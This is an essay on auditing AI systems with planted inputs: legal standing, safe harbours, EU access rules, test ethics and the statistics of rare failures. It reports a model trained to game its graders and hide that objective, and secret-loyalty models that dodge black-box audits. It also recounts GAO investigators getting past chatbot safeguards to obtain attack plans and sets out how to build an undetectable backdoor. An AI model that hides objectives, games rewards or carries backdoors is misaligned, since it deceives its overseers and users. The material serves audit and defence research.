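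In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court could have reconsidered how far this reasoning extends. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites didn't say whether their rooms were accessible. She had no plans to stay at the Acheson hotel. She dropped her claims after another court disciplined one of her lawyers, and the Court dismissed the case as moot. It left open whether someone can sue over missing information they never intended to use. Only Justice Thomas answered that question, and he would have ruled against her.

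*Havens* is still good law, but it doesn't clearly cover tests of software. In that case, an agent lied to Coleman, a real Black woman. If a researcher sends a screening service 40 invented CVs and those with African-American names score lower, the service has discriminated only against invented applicants. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Chicago let job testers sue under the main employment discrimination law, but they were real people who had applied in person. An auditor who expects to go to court would do better to recruit testers who belong to the group in question and apply under their own names.

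The organisation that ran the test might be able to sue for its own losses. The fair-housing group in *Havens* could do so because Havens' conduct had allegedly impaired its counselling work. But in 2024 the Supreme Court called *Havens* an unusual case and said that an organisation can't gain standing simply by spending money to oppose what the defendant does.

Government agencies don't have this problem, and one of them brought the clearest case in which a matched pair exposed an automated hiring system. In 2020 a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired tutors to teach English online, and the company rejected her immediately. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, she applied again the next day, changing only her date of birth to make herself younger, and the company offered her an interview. The commission sued, alleging that the software automatically rejected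 women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants.

A single pair with different results was enough to prompt a complaint here, although it would be weak evidence about a system whose answers vary. The commission could then demand records that no outside tester could see.

Two other cases settled without a ruling on what the tests had proved. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups invented a property company and submitted dozens of housing adverts to Facebook, which let them exclude families with children from the audience. When Facebook settled the following year, it removed several targeting options for housing, job and credit adverts and agreed to let the groups test its advertising system. The agreement gave the groups a contractual right to plant inputs, which most auditors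 lack.

Open Communities, a fair-housing group in Illinois, sued the landlord Harbor Group Management in 2023 over an automated leasing assistant. The group alleged that the assistant turned away people who wanted to pay with housing vouchers, and the parties settled in 2024. Testers can detect a blanket refusal like this with a single enquiry that mentions a voucher, so they don't need a matched pair.

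### Asking companies for protection

Testers who can't rely on the law can ask companies to promise not to punish them. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises in March 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also agree not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a proper way to appeal. Trusted universities or nonprofits could decide which researchers qualify, to keep criminals from exploiting these protections.

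HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that invite outsiders to look for security flaws, turned part of this into a standard text in January. An organisation that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive restrictive terms to a limited extent. It also promises to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. HackerOne's guidance adds that the organisation shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and can't withdraw the protection afterwards.

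The promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. An employer could therefore authorise tests of its own CV screener, but not of the language model it rents from another company. The tester may have no way of knowing which parts of the system belong to the screener and which to the model.

The main AI developers have been slow to offer this much. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer protected outside testers comprehensively. HackerOne's January 2026 announcement didn't name any AI developer as an adopter. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but the May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bug-bounty policy on HackerOne didn't mention the AI safe harbour.

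Anthropic's safe harbour in that policy covers infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations fall outside the programme, though the company invites people to report them by email. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Participants must register accounts with a HackerOne email address, label their requests, and not disclose a flaw without Anthropic's written permission. Those conditions make sense for security research but not for a covert audit, which should use accounts that look ordinary and be publishable without the operator's consent.

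OpenAI also prefers testers it knows. CyberScoop reports that the company selects members of its testing network by application and commissions their work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

Companies have good reasons to restrict tests. Fraudsters create false accounts to advertise fake jobs and flats, and if a platform exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, many fraudsters would make that claim. Companies also need to protect users' privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, profiled millions of Facebook users with data from an academic's app. And a tester trying to get weapon-making instructions from a chatbot types much the same thing as someone who plans to use them.

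Privacy and safety arguments against covert testing are much weaker for some tests than for others. A matched pair of invented CVs exposes nobody's personal data and gives the tester no dangerous knowledge. In 2021, Facebook cited privacy when it closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts, and implied that a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this. The commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

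The fraud and security arguments justify checking who testers are, but the operator doesn't have to check before the test. A university could keep a sealed list of its researchers' test accounts and reveal an entry only if the operator suspended that account. The operator would still have its fraud filter, and the test would stay secret until the filter caught an account.

### Researchers and regulators in Europe

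European law gives researchers a right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the largest platforms and search engines, those that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It offers two routes:

- Researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the platform, in real time where technically possible.
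- Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can ask for internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. This route opened in October 2025.

Both routes are for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children. Neither gives researchers an express right to create false accounts or send planted inputs. The personalised feeds that Solarova and colleagues' TikTok accounts received, for example, are hard to describe as publicly accessible data. Vetted access could complement such a test, because internal records would show what TikTok recommended to real teenagers. But requesting the data alerts the platform to what the researchers are studying. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues thought it unclear whether the DSA's access rules applied to chatbots at all.

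The Commission has begun to enforce the rules on public data. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made access too burdensome, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches. One concerned researchers, whom X's terms had banned from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. So a platform's terms of service can themselves breach the DSA, at least where they block access that Article 40 guarantees, but this doesn't yet help someone who uses a false account.

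Regulators have powers that researchers lack, and some of these allow deception.

| Who tests | Legal basis | What they can do | Does the operator know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National product regulators | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14 | Acquire samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them | Not necessarily |
| National consumer regulators | Regulation 2017/2394, Article 9 | Buy goods or services under a cover identity | Not necessarily |
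| European Commission | DSA, Articles 69 and 72 | Inspect large platforms and order access to their databases and algorithms | Yes |
| European Commission | AI Act, Article 92 | Evaluate general-purpose AI models | Yes |

Legislators wrote the first of these powers for physical goods such as toys and toasters. The AI Act extends it to AI systems and lets regulators use it remotely, as they would need to when testing a screening service that exists only online. An official could sign up as a small employer and send matched pairs without announcing an audit. Operators then couldn't prepare for a known date, although the official's accounts would still have to look ordinary. American agencies have tested chatbots covertly too.

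Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can evaluate a model to check whether the company complies, if the company's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through the developer interface or by other means, including access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

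A formal request has to state its purpose and the period for access, which gives the company a chance to prepare. Officials would therefore still need to quietly send some of the same inputs through ordinary accounts before making the request.

### What tests cost other people

A lawful test can still harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2021 researchers at Princeton University emailed websites under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy laws. Some recipients, who ran small blogs, took the emails as a threat to sue and worried for days or paid for legal advice. The lead researcher apologised and stopped the study. Princeton's ethics board had decided beforehand that the project wasn't research on human subjects, because the questions were about websites' procedures.

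An AI audit can go wrong in the same way if its planners forget that there is a recruiter at the end of the pipeline. American rules for federally funded research on people allow deception without consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Researchers should tell people afterwards where appropriate. For a CV audit, these rules suggest reporting results by company or system, without naming the person who rejected the invented applicant.

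Recruiters' time is easier to estimate. If each of the 83,000 applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent took one minute to read, recruiters spent about 1,400 hours on them, or 13 hours per company. A Fortune 500 company can spare that time more easily than a firm whose only recruiter would lose 40 minutes to 40 planted CVs for one vacancy. An invented candidate who holds one of five interview slots takes an interview from a real applicant, which is a far greater loss than a minute of reading, so testers should decline invitations immediately. A test too small to detect anything wastes everyone's time, which is an ethical reason to calculate the sample size first.

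Volunteers may have less time to spare than recruiters. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, learned that University of Minnesota researchers had sent them deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would notice. The maintainers banned contributions from the whole university and re-examined its earlier ones. Conference organisers who hide markers in papers are also testing unpaid reviewers, although those reviewers have a rule to follow.

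False job adverts can mislead real applicants. To avoid this, Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every fictitious advert and profile that it wasn't real. That protects job seekers, but a language model that reads the whole profile will also read the disclaimer and may then treat the profile as a test. An auditor could instead test as an employer using a listing hidden from the public, or take the advert down within hours and write to anyone who applied.

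Planted content can also persist after the test. Deleting a page doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Google's engineers got Bing to return an unrelated page for "hiybbprqag", which did little harm because nobody else searches for that string. But an invented opening time might send someone on a wasted journey, and an invented drug dose could cause much more serious harm. Markers should therefore be meaningless strings where possible. If the auditor needs a believable fact, it should be one that nobody would act on.

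Some tests produce outputs that are dangerous or illegal to keep. If a bank's chatbot reveals a stranger's balance, the auditor has proved the flaw and shouldn't collect more balances. If a system gives working instructions for a weapon, the auditor should store them securely and publish only a summary. Possessing sexual images of children is a serious crime in the United States, with no general exemption for research, so an outside auditor should not try to make an image generator produce them, even to show that it can.

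Auditors who find a dangerous fault should usually warn the operator before they publish. Security researchers have settled customs for this, but AI testers often have to guess whom to tell and how long to wait. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for a standard report form and a shared centre to pass reports on, since a flaw in one model often appears in others. The operator also learns from the warning exactly which inputs to repair. Before sending it, an auditor should save dated copies of the evidence and keep back some similar inputs, to check later whether the operator fixed the fault or only the examples.

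## Reading positive and null results

When an auditor reports a fault, the company may reply that it is extremely rare or that the latest update has already fixed it. Even after proving that the fault exists, the auditor may be unable to answer either reply. An auditor can reach three conclusions about a behaviour, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | One confirmed case |
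| It occurs at a given rate | A random sample from a defined set of inputs, with every result counted |
| It never occurs | A test of every possible input, or a guarantee based on how the system is built |

In the earlier example, a bank's chatbot might reveal another customer's balance. The auditor should compare any leaked figure with the real balance, because the chatbot may have made it up. One match is enough to show that the chatbot can leak balances. Estimating how many customers have been affected requires a random sample of real conversations, or something close to it. Testing can't show that a leak will never happen, because nobody can send every possible message. To promise that, the bank could give the chatbot no access to other customers' records.

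### GAO's covert tests of chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, covertly tested whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, describes four tests, and the chatbot eventually helped in all of them.

With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and one meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It identified each platform in the published results by a randomly assigned letter. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each platform once.

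Brinsa (2026) adds in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as people with little knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, so they adapted their requests as they went. They planned to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it produced none. Each test took less than 12 hours.

Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them each time. One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company said a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and a third to suggestions of something less harmful. Two companies deleted parts of the chat history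 the day after testing, and according to Brinsa, GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

A chatbot can write a confident plan that would never work, so GAO's investigators consulted specialists, did their own research and visited some of the suggested locations. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) describes mistakes they found. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and high walls would have been an obstacle at another location. GAO still judged the information from all four platforms viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. It did not check every step, for reasons of safety and time.

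These tests are strong evidence that each platform's safeguards could fail in spring 2026, because one viable plan from a platform is enough to show that. They are weaker evidence of how much the chatbots would help an attacker. According to the web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. None of the four tests included a person working without a chatbot, so they did not measure the time saved.

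The four successes don't establish a success rate either. The true rate on any one platform could be as low as 5%, because a test with a 5% chance of success works on the first try one time in 20. If all four platforms had the same success rate, four successes out of four would put it at 47% or more with 95% confidence (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). But that would be the rate for determined investigators who had up to 24 hours, not for ordinary users or even typical attackers.

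The rate also depends on what the auditor counts. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found three that fell short of its current policies. The rate is 0.9% if the auditor counts responses and 100% if the auditor counts tests, since the one test of ChatGPT succeeded. Both figures can be correct, but neither is the rate among real conversations.

The tests also can't be used to rank the platforms, even by someone who knows which platform each letter stands for. All four tests had the same overall result. Platforms A and B faced a different scenario from C and D, so any difference between A and C could be due to the scenario. A and B had the same scenario, but the investigators tested each only once and adapted their requests to its replies. Random assignment stopped GAO from choosing the harder scenario for a particular company, but it can't average out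 chance differences with only one test per platform.

Ranking the platforms would require many independent tests of each one on both scenarios. If one platform gave in during 60% of such tests and another during 40%, GAO would need about 97 tests of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 hours per test, that would take more than 2,300 hours.

All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests. That may well be true, but GAO's results can't show whether it is. Someone would have to test the current versions with both the old requests and new ones.

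### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose instead that all four platforms had resisted for 24 hours. At the 95% level, four failed attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, because attempts that each have a 53% chance of succeeding would still fail four times in a row about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The same calculation gives an upper bound for any number of tests in which every attempt fails.

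Let p be the true failure rate, and suppose that an auditor runs n independent tests.

1. The chance that one test finds no failure is 1 − p, so the chance that all n find none is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

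This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended to doctors in 1983 for treatments that had not yet harmed anyone. For 30 tests it gives 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which could still mean 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To lower the bound to 100 failures in the same number of conversations, the auditor would need 3 million clean tests.

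When an audit finds no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so for 3,000 tests the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.16%. The failure shows that the behaviour is possible, but the two results give similar evidence about how often it occurs.

The rule also assumes that the auditor would have reported the result either way. Suppose 20 vendors sell chatbots that each fail 0.1% of the time, and each vendor pays for 3,000 tests. On average, one vendor will see no failures by luck. If only that vendor publishes, its customers will see a correctly calculated bound and not know that the other 19 vendors' tests found failures.

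### When the bound doesn't hold

The rule of three applies only to the kind of inputs the auditor sampled. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations about a particular pair of drugs and never otherwise. If 1% of customers ask about that pair, the overall failure rate is 0.2%. An auditor who never asks about it could run a million tests without seeing a failure and calculate an upper bound of 0.0003%, which is more than 600 times too low.

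Auditors often choose difficult inputs. If these really are harder than what customers send, 3,000 tests without a failure are stronger evidence that the system is reliable than the same result with ordinary questions. But the auditor can't say how much stronger without knowing how often the system fails on each kind of input.

Tests that resemble each other provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If every wording of a scenario always gives the same result, the auditor has really run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. For cases in between, a standard approximation is

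effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of wordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results of two wordings of the same scenario. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 tests are worth about 144, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 2%. An auditor who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from those results, so it has to come from earlier tests or remain an assumption.

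Updates also weaken the bound. If an auditor runs 300 tests a week for ten weeks and the operator replaces the model after the eighth, only the last 600 tests apply to the new version, and its bound is 0.5%. The earlier tests are still relevant if the update was small, but an outsider rarely knows whether it was. A change to the hidden instructions or a filter can matter as much as a new model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

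Some researchers try to predict rare failures from the cases that come closest to failing. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output in response to each of many prompts. If that probability is one in a million for a prompt, the model will almost certainly pass an ordinary test on it, but it is still a thousand times more likely to fail than on a prompt where the probability is one in a billion.

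They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. Their model implies that

−log₁₀(highest probability) = C × n^(−a)

where n is the number of prompts, and the researchers estimate C and a from the riskiest prompts in a smaller set. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a fall of one-third. After another hundredfold increase it should shrink by a third again, to 4, so the riskiest of a million prompts would fail about once in 10,000 attempts.

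The method could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as Jones and colleagues had used. An auditor with black-box access would find it hard to copy, though, because they could read very small probabilities from the model itself. Someone who sees only text replies would have to send a prompt about a billion times to measure a probability of one in a billion.

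The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts and that risk will keep rising smoothly as the number of prompts grows. It can't predict the failure of a system that behaves perfectly until it receives one exact phrase.

### Backdoors that querying can't find

Someone who builds a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to anyone who only sends inputs and reads outputs. Their construction uses digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. Creating a signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the public key can verify it.

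Suppose a bank hires a dishonest contractor to build software that approves or rejects loan applications.

1. The contractor trains an ordinary model and creates a pair of keys.
2. The contractor adds a step that reads unimportant details of the application, such as the last digits of long lists of transactions, as a possible signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is valid, the software reverses the model's decision. Otherwise it returns the model's normal answer.
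4. The contractor can now sell approvals. For each buyer, the secret key shows which digits to change.

An auditor who finds any input on which the altered software differs from the original has found a valid signature without the key, so finding the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. If forging one takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses, an auditor who had sent a trillion applications a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

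The theorem assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also requires the input to have room for a signature a few hundred bits long, which a photograph or a long document would have but a short form might not. Finally, the auditor must not have obtained a triggered application, because sending it to the software, changing one digit and sending it again would expose the backdoor.

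An auditor who could read the software might notice the step that checks signatures. But for certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain undetectable to someone with the complete model and its training data. These backdoors require further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and the contractor has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. A bank could prevent that by supplying the random numbers itself. It could also block the loan backdoor by rounding every figure before the software processes it, which would destroy the signature.

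The theorem matters to auditors because it means that no feasible number of clean queries can show that a system has no backdoor if its builder may be both dishonest and competent. It doesn't show that any company has built such a backdoor.

### Anthropic's search for a hidden objective

Most hidden behaviour would probably be less well protected. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose. The model gave answers that it had learned would score well with the automated graders used in training, even when those answers served users worse. For example, it had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not chocolate belonged in the dish.

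Four teams then looked for something wrong with the model without knowing what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, studying the model's internal activity and trying to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and it did not find the objective.

The comparison by itself is weak evidence that access made the difference. If access were irrelevant and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams' methods are better evidence, because they relied partly on material that the unsuccessful team didn't have. But one failure doesn't show that prompting couldn't have worked, since another team might have happened to ask for enough recipes.

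A narrower behaviour can be harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report using five prompting techniques to look for models' secret loyalty to a politician. None of the techniques ever detected it when the auditors didn't know whom the models favoured. When the auditors did know, no technique detected it in more than 17% of attempts.

### Whether auditors need to see inside

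These results support an earlier argument by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors should have two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activity, and lets auditors retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. What they call outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its documentation, training data and internal test results.

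"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" gives five reasons not to rely on black-box access. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they may miss unusual failures. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Their choice of inputs can mislead them, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the answers without repairing the fault. Explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable, and they give engineers little help with repairs.

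Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an auditing company, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, that all five points were wrong. She accepted several of them as facts but denied that they were flaws. She argued that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs it should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find only fixable problems. She doesn't care what the system's reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

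O'Neil responded to the danger of poorly chosen inputs by saying that she doesn't use invented ones. She uses all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated real people. That avoids the problem of the untested pair of drugs, at least for problems that have already affected enough customers. But she gets these records from companies that cooperate or regulators that can demand them, and a tester with 40 invented CVs doesn't have them. She therefore has more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it.

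O'Neil's example, a health-care algorithm sold by Optum, strongly supports her position. American hospitals used the algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined real patients' records at one hospital and found that Black patients at the score for automatic enrolment had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an auditor who changed only the race on a patient's record would have found no change in the score.

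Obermeyer and colleagues also found the cause of the disparity, which required knowing what the algorithm predicted. It predicted patients' future costs, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. O'Neil is right that the harm was established without this explanation. But no one could fix the disparity without finding its cause, and here the auditors were well placed to find it.

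O'Neil's approach works best for harms that are common enough to show up in records. It can't assess a system before launch, and a backdoor that nobody has used won't appear in the data. The objection from Casper and colleagues is strongest in such cases, although Goldwasser's theorem shows that even complete access to a model may not be enough to find a backdoor. Casper and colleagues also recommend that audit reports state what access the auditors had. This would help readers of either kind of audit, because a report of no hidden behaviour means much less from a team that could only send prompts.

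### Why results don't reveal intent

Planted inputs share a limit that O'Neil accepts. They can show that changing a name changed a decision, but not what the system responded to or what anyone at the company wanted. The difference in decisions could come from a rule an employee wrote on purpose, a pattern in old hiring data, or a parser that mangles certain spellings. Finding which part of the pipeline caused it narrows the possibilities but doesn't establish a motive.

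This applies to models as well as to companies. FedScoop quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as saying that the chatbot platforms "want to help the users", but the tests don't support that explanation over others. A model may have produced the information because it classified the request as harmless, because a filter missed it, or because training rewarded it for following instructions. The model's stated reasons are also output, and may not describe what happened inside it.

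Intent matters because American discrimination law distinguishes between treating people differently on purpose and applying a neutral rule that harms one group more. A matched pair can be good circumstantial evidence of deliberate discrimination, especially when the outcome switches at a precise age, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged in the iTutorGroup case. Stronger evidence would come from the code, the e-mails of the people who wrote it, and what the company did once it knew about the gap. An auditor can help with the last by sending the company a dated report, so that it can't later claim it didn't know.
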